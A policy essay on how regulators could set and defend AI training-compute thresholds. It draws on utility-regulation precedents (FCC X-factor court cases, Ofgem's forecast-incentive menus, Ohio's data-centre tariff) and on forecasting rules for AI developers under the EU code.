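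The opposing experts should also state what result would change their minds. In May 2025 the Georgia staff proposed a simple version of this, under which the company would have to submit a new forecast if peak demand differed from the old one by 8% or more. Georgia Power then expected a peak of 18,770 MW in summer 2026, so a peak about 1,500 MW higher or lower would have required a new forecast. An AI forecast would need a much wider margin, since the top of Kumar and Manning's range for the start of 2027 is about three times the bottom.

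Each party should also say which threshold it would want if its opponents' forecast turned out to be right, a commitment the Georgia hearing lacked. A safety group that would choose 10^25 FLOP on either forecast, or a developer that would choose 10^27 on either, isn't really arguing about the forecast, and the regulator can stop spending time on it. Any settlement should reach the other parties at least two weeks before the hearing so they can question witnesses about it properly.

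If the experts give evidence together, the whole process could fit into about four months: one for the opposing forecasts, one for data requests and model access, one for the joint statement and hearing, and one for the decision.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, provides for a much narrower hearing. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. The summary mentions no right for outside experts or affected groups to take part. Changes to the compute threshold would go through written public comments instead,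 with no cross-examination. The summary mentions only a power to raise the threshold.

Putting the burden of proof on the Secretary makes sense when the government wants to stop a particular company's work, but it is harder to defend if the company holds most of the evidence. The bill partly deals with this by requiring the very largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which could inspect unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. Their staff would be the natural expert witnesses, although the developers would be paying them. Developers one tier down would undergo only an annual independent compliance audit. For developers below both tiers, the Secretary might have to prove a danger even though no one independent had inspected the company.

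Forty-five days is too short for the full procedure, and an emergency is a bad time to start arguing about methods. If a regular threshold hearing had already established which tests count and how much experts trust them, an emergency hearing could focus on whether the model in question had failed one of those tests.

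## Choosing one number from a disputed range and defending it in court

A contested hearing usually leaves a regulator with a range of forecasts. Georgia's commissioners approved a settlement without choosing between theirs, but a compute threshold has to be a single figure. If an American agency sets it, a developer or advocacy group harmed by the figure can usually ask a court to review the agency's reasoning. The FCC ran into trouble this way with the X-factor it set for telephone companies in 1997. A federal appeals court sent the number back to the agency in *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Cir. 1999), and the FCC was still defending it four years later.

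### How the FCC arrived at 6.5%

Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies an access charge for carrying each end of a call. The FCC capped these charges, letting them rise each year by inflation minus a percentage called X. In May 1997 the FCC announced an X of 6.5% for every local company under the cap. Until then the companies could choose 4.0%, 4.7% or 5.3%, according to the FCC's *Order on Remand* (2003). Each tenth of a percentage point was worth $23 million in access charges.

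Most of the 6.5% was a forecast that past productivity gains would continue. The FCC defined this part as

X = (local companies' productivity growth − US productivity growth) + (US input price growth − local companies' input price growth).

If the companies' productivity grew 3 points faster than the national economy's, and the prices of their labour and equipment rose 2 points more slowly, X would be 5%.

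The FCC's staff and AT&T each calculated X for every year from 1986 to 1995. AT&T paid access charges, so it gained from a high X, while the local companies gained from a low one. The FCC gave most weight to its staff's figures and some to AT&T's, and averaged both over six periods that all ended in 1995.

| Average X for the period starting in | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
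| FCC staff | 5.2% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| AT&T | 6.2% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The FCC treated 5.2% to 6.3% as the reasonable range and chose 6.0%. It then added a "consumer productivity dividend" of 0.5% so customers would share in the gains it expected from price caps. The local companies sued, and the judges rejected every reason the FCC had given for 6.0%.

The staff's figure for 1986 was −0.5%, far below any other year. The FCC called it "improbably low" and gave the ten-year average less weight. Including 1986 lowers the average from 5.9% to 5.2%, a difference worth about $160 million. The judges had let agencies drop outliers before, once because a study showed the outlier was wrong and once because skewed data would have given oil pipelines a windfall. This time the FCC's only reason was that the figure was far from the others.

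The FCC also discounted the 1991–95 average because a jump in national productivity had made the 1992 figure low. But X measures the difference between the telephone companies and the national economy, so a change in the national economy should count.

Next, the FCC pointed to an upward trend in the last few years of data. Judge Williams, who wrote the opinion, split the figures for those years into the formula's two parts.

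| Year | Productivity part | Input-price part | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.21 | 3.21 | 3.4% |
| 1993 | 1.44 | 3.26 | 4.7% |
| 1994 | 3.69 | 1.71 | 5.4% |
| 1995 | 1.78 | 5.04 | 6.8% |

The total rises steadily, but neither of its parts does. Williams asked, "Where's the trend?" X had also risen until 1990 and then fallen until 1992, so the later rise could have been half a cycle.

The FCC's use of AT&T's figures was no easier to defend. The FCC had already adopted the parts of AT&T's method it considered sound, so any remaining gap between the two sets of figures presumably came from parts it had rejected. Yet it used AT&T's higher figures to raise the top of the range and to pick a number near it. The D.C. Circuit suggested a possible defence, that the FCC wanted some protection in case it had been wrong to reject those parts, but the FCC had never given that reason.

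The dividend dated from 1990, when all the productivity data came from before price caps and so did not reflect the incentives they created. By 1997, half the data came from the price-cap years. The FCC's lawyers argued for keeping the dividend because companies would have a new incentive once they no longer had to share high profits with customers. But nobody had explained why the new incentive would be worth the same 0.5% as the old one.

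So the FCC lost over how it chose a single number from the range. The judges didn't reject the staff's annual figures or say that 6.0% was too high. The FCC won on another issue, where the long-distance company MCI wanted an X based only on interstate business. The court accepted the FCC's admission that the evidence didn't allow it to measure any difference.

The FCC could have made a better argument for a high X. Companies earning less than 10.25% on their investment could raise their charges the following year, while customers had just lost their share of high profits. The rules would therefore partly offset an X that was too high but not one that was too low. The FCC would have needed to quantify this effect, but it would not have had to explain away its own data.

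### A settlement and a second defeat

After the ruling, the FCC asked for comments on three ways to recalculate X, then adopted a plan that AT&T, Sprint and four large local companies had negotiated. In *Access Charge Reform, Price Cap Performance Review for Local Exchange Carriers* (2000), the FCC explained that X stayed at 6.5% but was no longer an estimate of productivity, only the speed at which charges would fall until they reached agreed targets. The plan also cut charges by $2.1 billion immediately and created a $650 million annual fund to subsidise service in areas where it was expensive to provide. The FCC expected the plan to end the argument over X for five years.

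Consumer groups sued, and the plan stood intact for 15 months. In *Texas Office of Public Utility Counsel v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Garza (2001), writing for the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld most of the plan but sent both numbers back to the FCC. Six studies had put the right size of the fund anywhere from $250 million to $3.9 billion. The FCC had defended $650 million by observing that some critics thought it too large and others too small, which Garza called "the Goldilocks approach to rulemaking". It had also relied on the agreement between companies with opposing interests, but Garza held that an agency must use its own judgement even when the parties are unanimous. The FCC also had to explain why it had set X at 6.5% rather than 0.065% or 65%.

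Agreement between opponents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have agreed on terms that other people pay for. This plan, for example, let the monthly line charge for households rise from $3.50 to as much as $6.50.

The FCC handled the fund much better in 2003. It set aside the $3.9 billion estimate because the documentation was too thin to check, and the $250 million estimate because nobody had described the study in detail or argued for using it. A consumer group's new estimate of $336 million left out businesses with several lines and changed the FCC's cost model in ways FCC staff could not verify. The FCC corrected the estimate and got $593 million. A study by FCC staff produced $978 million, which became the top of the range.

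The FCC then explained that it wanted a figure near the bottom because a fund that was too small would be easier to enlarge than one that was too large would be to cut, and companies could recover the shortfall through other charges in the meantime. Lowering the figure to $593 million, however, would have left another $57 million in charges that the FCC wanted to shrink.

The FCC's defence of 6.5% was weaker. Nobody had proposed a different figure, and the FCC called the results "strikingly similar" to its staff's forecast. But the staff had predicted that companies with 6% of telephone lines would reach their targets in the first year, and the actual share was 36%.

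### How courts review predictions

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law on how agencies make rules, American courts ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", not whether its forecast was the best one available. In practice, they check that the agency looked at the relevant data and explained how it got from the data to its choice. The agency has to give that explanation when it makes the decision, because its lawyers can't supply a better one afterwards.

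The Supreme Court has been lenient about agencies' predictions. In *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), it upheld the FCC's ban on new common ownership of a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. The FCC couldn't prove that the ban would produce more diverse views, but the Court held that complete factual support for such a forecast was neither possible nor necessary.

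In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed nuclear regulators' assumption that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. It also noted that the regulators had disclosed the uncertainty, and that cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation offset this optimistic one.

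Courts can also uphold an agency's decision when its data are thin. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the FCC had relaxed limits on media ownership after predicting that this would not reduce ownership by women and minorities. It had only rough counts, but it had acknowledged their gaps and asked for better evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision and said that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies.

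*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still defer to an agency's findings of fact and policy choices. Garza relied on *Chevron* to accept the FCC's view that "affordable" telephone rates were only a goal, and a court today would have to decide that question itself. His objections to the $650 million and the 6.5% did not depend on *Chevron*. In an AI case, judges would decide whether "training" includes the computation used to make synthetic data, but they would defer to a well-explained choice between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, provided Congress had validly given the agency that choice.

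Courts can defer to an agency's number even when its analysis has flaws. In 2017 the FCC set an X-factor of 2.0% for some business lines, using government productivity data that combined telecoms with broadcasting. It thought 2.0% was probably too high but said it couldn't measure the bias or be sure of its direction. Judge Grasz, writing for the Eighth Circuit in *Citizens Telecommunications v. FCC* (2018), found that the analysis was "not a model of clarity" and included a mistaken remark about the lack of studies with lower figures, since one company's study had supported 1.7%. The court still upheld the 2.0% because the evidence on how to adjust the data conflicted.

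The contrast with 1999 is a little uncomfortable because it might lead an agency to conclude that explaining less is safer. The FCC lost when it gave detailed reasons that its own figures contradicted, and won when it said the data were too poor to adjust. However, the Goldilocks ruling limits how little an agency can explain.

The same 2018 case includes a closer parallel to an AI threshold. The FCC had to decide when a county had enough competition to escape price caps. It decided that a county qualified if at least half of its business locations were within half a mile of a competitor, or if at least three quarters of its census blocks had cable broadband. The FCC compared the risks of regulating too much and too little at different levels, then set the cut-offs somewhat higher than the analysis required, as a precaution. The court upheld these cut-offs too.

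EU courts apply a similar test to the European Commission's complex technical assessments, looking for a "manifest error" rather than substituting their own view. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about the predicted effects of a merger, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. That check can be demanding. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification of some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected carcinogen because the scientific committee had used a particle density that didn't account for clumping. The court could likewise annul a new compute threshold based on a badly chosen efficiency figure.

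### When experience undercuts the prediction

An American agency that relies on a prediction also has a duty to revisit it. In 1972 the FCC adopted cable television rules based on a compromise between industries, largely to clear the way for a new copyright law. Congress passed that law in 1976, but the FCC refused to reconsider the rules. In *Geller v. FCC* (1979), the D.C. Circuit told the agency to examine whether the rules still served the public interest, since their original justification no longer applied.

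When several applicants wanted the same broadcast licence, the FCC favoured owners who promised to manage the station themselves, because it predicted they would run it better. Susan Bechtel, an applicant who lost out under this policy, challenged it in the *Bechtel* cases. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to answer her criticism, and in 1993 it found the answer unconvincing and struck the policy down. After 28 years, the FCC had essentially no evidence that the policy produced better stations. The court held that an agency free to act on predictions must also check whether they come true.

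That duty is hard to enforce because someone has to bring a case, and courts give agencies wide discretion over timing. Grasz recounts that the FCC's 2000 plan set temporary X-factors for business lines, which the FCC was supposed to revisit by 2005 but did not do so until 2017. For most of that time X equalled inflation, so the caps stayed frozen.

### Four ways to choose

Courts review an agency's reasons for choosing a number, but they don't tell it how to choose. Suppose five experts estimate the minimum training compute that could enable a model to carry out a particular dangerous task in the next two years. In this invented example, four of them say 6 × 10^25, 10^26, 1.5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The fifth expects a much more efficient training method to spread and says 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Mainstream forecasts have recently underestimated AI progress, so a regulator can't assume that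 the fifth expert is wrong.

The midpoint of the range is less neutral than it looks, because it can be calculated in two ways. The ordinary midpoint is about 10^26. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, it is √(5 × 10^24 × 2 × 10^26), or about 3.2 × 10^25. If the fifth expert is right, both figures are too high. A midpoint also depends only on the highest and lowest answers. If the fifth expert had said 5 × 10^23, the logarithmic midpoint would have fallen to 10^25.

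Pooling the forecasts uses every expert's answer. The simplest pooled figure is the median, 10^26, which would stay the same however low the fifth expert's forecast went. This limits the influence of a crank, but it also limits the influence of an expert whose low forecast is correct. Pooling probabilities is better. If each expert gets equal weight and, for simplicity, is certain of their own answer, the pooled forecast gives a 20% chance that the danger begins at 5 × 10^24 and an 80% chance that it begins at 6 × 10^25 or above. The regulator can then see how much weight the low forecast carries, but still has to choose a number.

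The break-even rule can tie the choice of threshold to the cost of error. For a duty that would avert harm worth three times its cost, the rule accepts at most a one-in-three chance that the danger begins below the threshold, which gives 6 × 10^25. If the harm averted is ten times the cost, the threshold drops to 5 × 10^24. The switch to the lower figure comes when the harm averted is five times the cost, so a cheap reporting duty might begin at the fifth expert's figure and an expensive testing duty at 6 × 10^25.

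The result then depends on the fifth expert's 20% weight, which comes only from the number of experts. If five more experts joined the majority, that weight would fall to 10% even if no one had learned anything new about AI. The weight should instead reflect how accurate each forecaster has been, whether opponents found mistakes in the fifth expert's method, and whether the other four all relied on the same data.

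In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one figure and the decision-maker must adopt one of them unchanged. Canada's telecom regulator used this method in 2023 to set what Quebecor would pay to use Rogers's mobile network. Extreme offers tend to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. This works well for dividing money but poorly for handling a warning, because the fifth expert's side could offer 5 × 10^24 and probably lose, or offer 4 × 10^25 and win a threshold it believes is eight times too high. An American agency would also have to justify the winning figure independently, since it can't let the parties decide for it.

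Of the four methods, only choosing a percentile based on the consequences of error lets the regulator give a court a reason for one particular number. It also requires the regulator to state how much weight the outlier gets.

### A record for a compute threshold

The California, New York and Illinois legislatures wrote 10^26 into their statutes. Legislatures generally don't have to justify such a choice with evidence, but an agency that set or changed the number would. The telephone cases suggest what a court would want to know if the agency in the invented case chose 6 × 10^25.

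| Likely question | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Why did the agency discount an estimate? | A specific flaw in its data or method, beyond its distance from the others |
| Why did it give weight to a method it had criticised? | A statement that the weight is a hedge against its own error, and the reason for its size |
| Why 6 × 10^25 rather than 3 × 10^25 or 10^26? | The models covered, the cost and the chance of missing the danger at each level |
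| Why should past growth continue? | The trend in each component, such as spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency |

All the estimates would have to count computation in the same way. If one forecast includes synthetic data and another leaves it out, they are forecasts of different quantities.

The agency also has to tell the public which options it is considering. In the 2018 case, the court threw out the FCC's complete deregulation of one type of business line because the original notice had not raised that possibility. Publishing a draft three weeks before the vote did not fix the problem. A notice that discussed only raising a compute threshold would be a risky basis for lowering it. American courts also generally expect agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a rule in time for comment, so a number based mainly on a developer's confidential results would be vulnerable.

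The agency also needs a reason for rounding its number. Rounding 6 × 10^25 up to 10^26 would make the rule easier to remember, but in the invented case it would raise the chance that the danger begins below the threshold from 20% to 40%. The agency could still defend the rounding if, for example, no developer planned a model between the two figures.

Finally, the agency should say what evidence would show that its forecast had failed. For a threshold of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that could carry out the dangerous task would be such evidence. Anyone asking the agency to reconsider could then cite the agency's own criterion.

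## Rewarding honest forecasts

An agency can reason carefully from the forecasts in its record and still set a bad threshold if the companies that supplied them had an incentive to skew them. Opposing experts catch some of this bias, but hearings are slow and expensive. Regulators have also tried to encourage honest forecasts by rewarding companies whose forecasts prove accurate or by making companies stake money on them.

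### What forecast errors cost in Britain

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, limits what the companies that own gas pipes and power lines can charge. In 2017 *Energy Consumers’ Missing Billions*, a report by the consumer charity Citizens Advice, estimated that these companies would make £7.5 billion in unjustified profit over an eight-year price control. Its low estimate was £3.5 billion and its high estimate was £11.1 billion.

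Most of the £7.5 billion came from Ofgem's errors rather than company dishonesty. Citizens Advice's *Energy networks making £7.5bn in unjustified profit over 8 years* attributes £3.4 billion to interest rates being lower than Ofgem expected, and £3 billion to Ofgem overestimating the risk to investors. Only £1.1 billion, about 15%, came from incentives that rewarded companies for inflating their cost estimates.

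The companies rejected all of it. Energy Networks Association's *Energy networks respond to Citizens Advice research on utility regulation* called the calculations "simply wrong" and pointed to a 2015 ruling by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on the cost of debt. According to Current News' *Citizens Advice wades back into network costs row*, the trade body said the charity had not fully counted the companies' borrowing costs, had underestimated their risks and had misunderstood how the price control worked. Citizens Advice's *NAO report is more evidence of “major windfall” for energy networks* reports that the National Audit Office later found that customers had paid electricity networks more than they should have. This finding supports the charity's claim that customers overpaid, but not its £7.5 billion figure.

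A network company knows more than Ofgem about the staff and equipment it needs, so rewarding honesty might have saved customers some of the £1.1 billion. But the company has no private knowledge of future interest rates or inflation. Inflation ran above forecast and helped give the networks another £5 billion between 2021/22 and 2024/25, according to Citizens Advice's *Energy networks to reap up to £7bn windfall from inflation loophole*.

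### A menu of contracts

Ofgem tried to deal with inflated cost estimates through its information quality incentive, which it first used in an early form in 2004. Each company's forecast determined its financial terms, so choosing a forecast meant choosing a contract from a menu.

The CMA described a later version in the appeal *British Gas Trading Limited*. Ofgem began with its own estimate of a company's efficient costs, which counts as 100 here. It then used the company's forecast to set a spending allowance, the share of any saving or overspend that the company would bear, and an upfront reward or penalty. The allowance was three quarters Ofgem's estimate and one quarter the company's forecast.

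Suppose a company privately expects to spend 100, and does.

| Forecast | Allowance | Company's share | Gain or loss against allowance | Upfront payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | -1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | -3.9 | -0.6 |

If the company forecasts 130, its allowance rises to 107.5. It then underspends by 7.5 and keeps 45% of that, or 3.4, but the upfront penalty of 3.9 is larger than this gain. The totals come from unrounded figures. Without the upfront payment, the most inflated forecast would have been the most profitable.

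A simpler menu shows why honesty wins. Let F be the forecast and x the actual cost, and pay the company

reward = G(F) + G′(F) × (x − F), where G(F) = (140 − F)² ÷ 160.

G(F) is what the company earns if its forecast is exactly right, and G′(F), the slope of that curve, sets how much it gains or loses for each unit of error. For a forecast of 100, G is 10 and the slope is −0.5, so the company starts with 10 and loses half of every pound it spends above 100. Three forecasts give these rewards:

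| Forecast | Actual cost 100 | Actual cost 120 | Actual cost 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | -10 |
| 120 | 7.5 | 2.5 | -2.5 |
| 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, the accurate forecast pays best. If costs turn out to be 120, a forecast of 120 earns 2.5, while forecasts of 100 and 140 earn nothing. This is because G curves upwards, and each contract is a straight line that touches the curve at its own forecast and lies below it everywhere else. In every row, a company never earns more by spending more, so it has no reason to waste money making a high forecast come true.

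The company doesn't need to be certain. If it thinks costs of 100 and 140 are equally likely, a forecast of 120 earns 2.5 on average and the other two earn nothing. The regulator therefore learns the company's average expectation from the menu, but not how unsure the company is.

Proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for stating their honest probabilities, have the same form. F is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With G(F) = F² − F, the formula becomes −(x − F)², so the penalty is the square of the error. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

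Squaring the error is essential because a regulator who penalized forecasts by their distance from the outcome would reward overconfidence. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

### Why Ofgem replaced the scheme

Ofgem presented *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* at an industry workshop in September 2018. More than halfway through the price controls for three of the four network sectors, companies' original forecasts were systematically higher than what they now expected to spend, by as much as 23% in one group. Ofgem accepted that some of the gap could reflect real savings, but suspected that companies had also inflated their forecasts despite the scheme.

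One weakness was the small penalty for exaggerated forecasts. In Ofgem's example, a gas network that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million earned £12.1 million, only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast accurately. Ofgem considered a tougher menu that would have raised the difference to £2 million.

The CMA's figures show a similar imbalance for UK Power Networks, whose forecast was about 13% above Ofgem's estimate. The company stood to earn £75 million if it spent what Ofgem thought necessary and to lose £345 million if it spent what it had forecast. That gave it a strong reason to cut costs, but if Ofgem's estimate was right, an accurate forecast would have earned the company only about £25 million more than the high one.

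A more basic problem is that the mathematics assumes a company can't influence the regulator's estimate, but Ofgem used the companies' own submissions to compare them with one another. Suppose a company that expects to spend 100 forecasts 110, which pushes Ofgem's estimate up to 105. Under the terms in the first table, its allowance would rise to about 106, and it would earn around 4.5 in total instead of the 1.7 it would earn with an honest forecast.

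The scheme was also hard to follow. The rule that gave a company's forecast a quarter of the weight seemed to reward high forecasts, and the upfront payment had to cancel that effect. Ofgem showed that it could drop the rule and still produce identical payoffs. Even with a good formula, managers may not forecast honestly if they don't understand that honest forecasts earn them the most.

Ofgem made matters worse by changing the terms late. It had planned to give no upfront reward to a company whose forecast matched Ofgem's estimate. After the companies submitted their plans, Ofgem made further cost adjustments that left no company eligible for a reward, so it moved the break-even point to 102.9. British Gas argued in its appeal that this gave the companies excessive benefits retrospectively. A reward announced after a forecast has been submitted can't make that forecast more honest, but it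 may encourage companies to lobby for better terms next time.

Ofgem replaced the scheme with one that assesses the quality and ambition of companies' business plans. Utility Week reported that Citizens Advice and a University of Exeter research group, which had accused networks of gaming the old scheme, welcomed its removal. Northern Gas Networks complained that judging quality and ambition would be "highly subjective". The new rewards are small. The consultancy Oxera puts the results in the latest price control between a penalty and a reward of about 0.12 percentage points of return on shareholders' capital, and six of the eight companies received a reward. Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending that companies had requested, so they are still asking for more than it thinks they need.

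### Ohio's data-centre tariff

Another way to get better forecasts is to make people pay for what they say they will need. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2025, about 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, for a total of 30,000 megawatts (MW) to run data centres. That was about three times the utility's peak demand in recent years. Georgia's regulatory staff had dealt with similar doubts by counting only signed contracts, and AEP Ohio set out to make signing one a serious commitment.

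The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved new terms for data centres on 9 July 2025. It chose a settlement backed by the utility, the commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate over one backed by technology companies and a manufacturers' energy group (PUCO, 2025). New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* lists the main terms for data centres above 25 MW: a 12-year contract, an exit fee worth three years of payments, and collateral equal to half the minimum charges. The law firm Vorys adds that customers must pay for up to 85% of the capacity they reserve, compared with 65% before. A data centre that reserved 1,000 MW and used 300 MW could therefore have to pay for 850 MW.

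Requests fell to about 13,000 MW at 36 sites when AEP Ohio asked developers to pay for an engineering study. After seeing the contracts, developers signed for 5,642 MW. The utility told the commission that the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, as intended.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's supreme court, disputes the starting figure of 30,000 MW. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) quotes the association's president as saying that the utility had given it to the media but never used it for planning. If so, the fall from 30,000 to 13,000 MW may show only that the first number was worthless. The fall from 13,000 to 5,642 MW is better evidence, because the developers who declined to sign had already paid for a study.

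It doesn't prove that the missing projects were speculative, because some developers may have taken real projects to states with easier terms. The tariff also came too late to cover 12,219 MW of earlier contracts, which make up 68% of the data-centre load now under agreement. Nobody will know for years how much power the data centres that signed will use.

Unlike Ofgem's menu, the tariff penalises only overestimates, by charging developers for power they reserve but don't use. A developer unsure whether it will need 500 or 1,000 MW therefore has a reason to reserve less than it expects to need on average. This suits a utility worried about building too much. An AI regulator usually has the opposite worry, that a developer will predict a dangerous capability too late, and copying the tariff directly would encourage late predictions.

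### Developers' forecasts under the EU code

European regulators already ask AI developers for forecasts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign it must divide each major risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They can give a time range or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

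A probability distribution is the input a scoring rule needs, but the code neither rewards accurate estimates nor penalizes poor ones. Under the code, the EU's AI Office will also treat information about future developments as "subject to change". That is reasonable because plans change, but it means a developer can submit a careless estimate at little risk.

The code lets developers use forecasts produced jointly with competitors. In March 2026 a task force of signatories and the AI Office discussed pooling and anonymising their estimates. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no decision on this at the group's July meeting, which covered copyright, monitoring after release and competition between developers.

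Pooling forecasts anonymously would probably make developers more candid. A named company that predicts a dangerous model within six months invites bad publicity and questions about whether it should continue, so it has a reason to conceal the forecast. The same forecast may also attract investors, which is a reason to exaggerate. Pooling should weaken both motives.

However, pooling can hide the forecast that matters most. Suppose five developers expect to reach the next cyberattack tier in 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 months. The median is 12 months, but the regulator has to be ready in six and needs to know which company to visit. It also can't score a company's record without knowing which forecasts that company made. With so few developers at the frontier, competitors might guess who made each forecast anyway.

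The AI Office could avoid most of this loss by receiving named estimates in confidence and publishing only the pooled results. It could then release each company's forecast once the predicted event had happened, or after two years. Companies would have less to fear from the release of an old forecast than a current one, and outsiders could still learn whose estimates deserved trust. Pooling the estimates before they reach the AI Office would be a much worse trade-off.

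### Putting a release date at stake

Regulators could also adapt Ohio's approach by attaching consequences to something developers value, such as releasing a model on schedule. In an invented example, a developer must choose between two options for the coming year. It can spend $5 million preparing for outside tests of a model that passes the next risk tier, and then release that model without delay. Or it can skip the preparation, but if a model passes the tier, the developer must wait three months for the tests, which would cost it $50 million.

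Preparing is cheaper on average whenever the developer thinks the chance of passing the tier is above 10%, because a 10% chance of a $50 million wait has an expected cost of $5 million, the same as preparing. The developer's choice therefore shows the regulator whether its private estimate is above or below 10%. If the wait were six months and cost $100 million, the dividing line would be 5%. A developer that predicted too little risk would bear the cost of its own mistake, and the regulator would never have to prove that the developer had lied.

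This works only if the regulator can tell when a model has passed the tier, and the definitions make that difficult. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies following the EU code, includes a tier for models that speed up machine-learning researchers more than twofold. In 2026 METR and Anthropic found it hard to say whether a model had crossed a similar threshold, even with access to internal data. The template's tier for chemical and biological weapons relies on proxy tests unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, contradicts them. A company could therefore pay a penalty because proxy tests placed its model past that tier, then learn a year later that the model had not passed it.

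One of Ofgem's options for replacing the menu was a sensible response to the same problem. A company would keep a larger share of its savings where Ofgem could estimate the costs independently. If Ofgem could estimate £600 million of a £1 billion plan, it might apply a 50% share to that part and 0% to the rest, for an overall share of 30%. An AI regulator could likewise attach the largest rewards to forecasts of training compute and smaller rewards to forecasts of results on tests it runs itself. It should attach no reward to forecasts of a tier that the developer defines and judges.

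The regulator also needs its own estimate, one that developers' forecasts can't influence. When the EU code came out in 2025, the experts who had led its drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development, and called for a foresight unit. The office has since done some of this work. In November 2026 it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

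A reward could also tempt developers to change the timing of the event they are forecasting. Suppose a regulator pays $10 million × (1 − (x − F)²) for a forecast of whether a model will pass a test by 31 December, where F is the forecast probability and x is 1 if a model passes and 0 if none does. A developer that forecasts 20% earns $9.6 million if no model passes and $3.6 million if one does. That $6 million difference is unlikely to make a large company delay a release, but it could easily persuade someone to move a test from December to January. A larger reward would make developers forecast more carefully, but it would also give them more reason to move tests. The regulator should therefore set the test dates itself and include unreleased models. If a developer responds by postponing the training run, its forecast will be no more honest, but the danger will arrive later.

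Penalties can also make developers say less. A company facing fines for wrong forecasts could leave the voluntary code, or give a range so wide that it can't be wrong. A scoring rule can discourage overly wide ranges. One such rule penalizes a 90% range by its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A range of 3 to 60 months receives 57 penalty points if the event occurs within it. A range of 6 to 18 months receives 12 points if the event occurs within it, and 52 if the event comes in month 20. The rule therefore penalizes a very wide range more than a narrow one that misses slightly, but a narrow range that misses badly receives the largest penalty.

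A scoring rule can't make a company stay in a voluntary scheme, so the regulator should fine companies only for withholding or falsifying a forecast, not for an honest error. An auditor can look for falsification without knowing whether the forecast will prove accurate, by checking that the estimate a developer sends to the AI Office matches the one its managers use to hire security staff, book computing capacity and brief the board.

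## Capture of the threshold-setting process

An interested group can distort a threshold even when the forecasts behind it are accurate, by influencing the officials and legislators who set it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that an industry has captured regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly shifts the rules away from the public interest and towards its own. They write mainly about industries, but accept that labour unions or activists could do the same.

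Suppose a regulator raises a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because a developer asked it to. The request is lobbying, whatever the result. If the developer had good evidence that models between the two figures are harmless, it persuaded the regulator honestly. If the regulator used the developer's test results because no others existed, it depended on industry data, which made it easy to mislead but doesn't show that anyone misled it. The decision is part of regulatory capture only if it harmed the public, the developer pushed for it knowing that it would, and other decisions fit the same pattern.

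Carpenter and Moss want evidence for each part of a claim that a regulator has been captured. Whoever makes the claim must say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that critics could show they are wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what an interest group wanted. They must also show that the group's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Those efforts can include bribes and job offers, although the article *Regulatory Capture* classes these as corruption rather than capture.

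Few accusations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator, and even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* criticises the definition as exceptionally demanding, mainly because people disagree about the public interest. The criticism is reasonable, but an accusation of capture should have to meet a high standard. Precautions need much less evidence, and a regulator can keep a record of its meetings without suspecting anyone who attends them.

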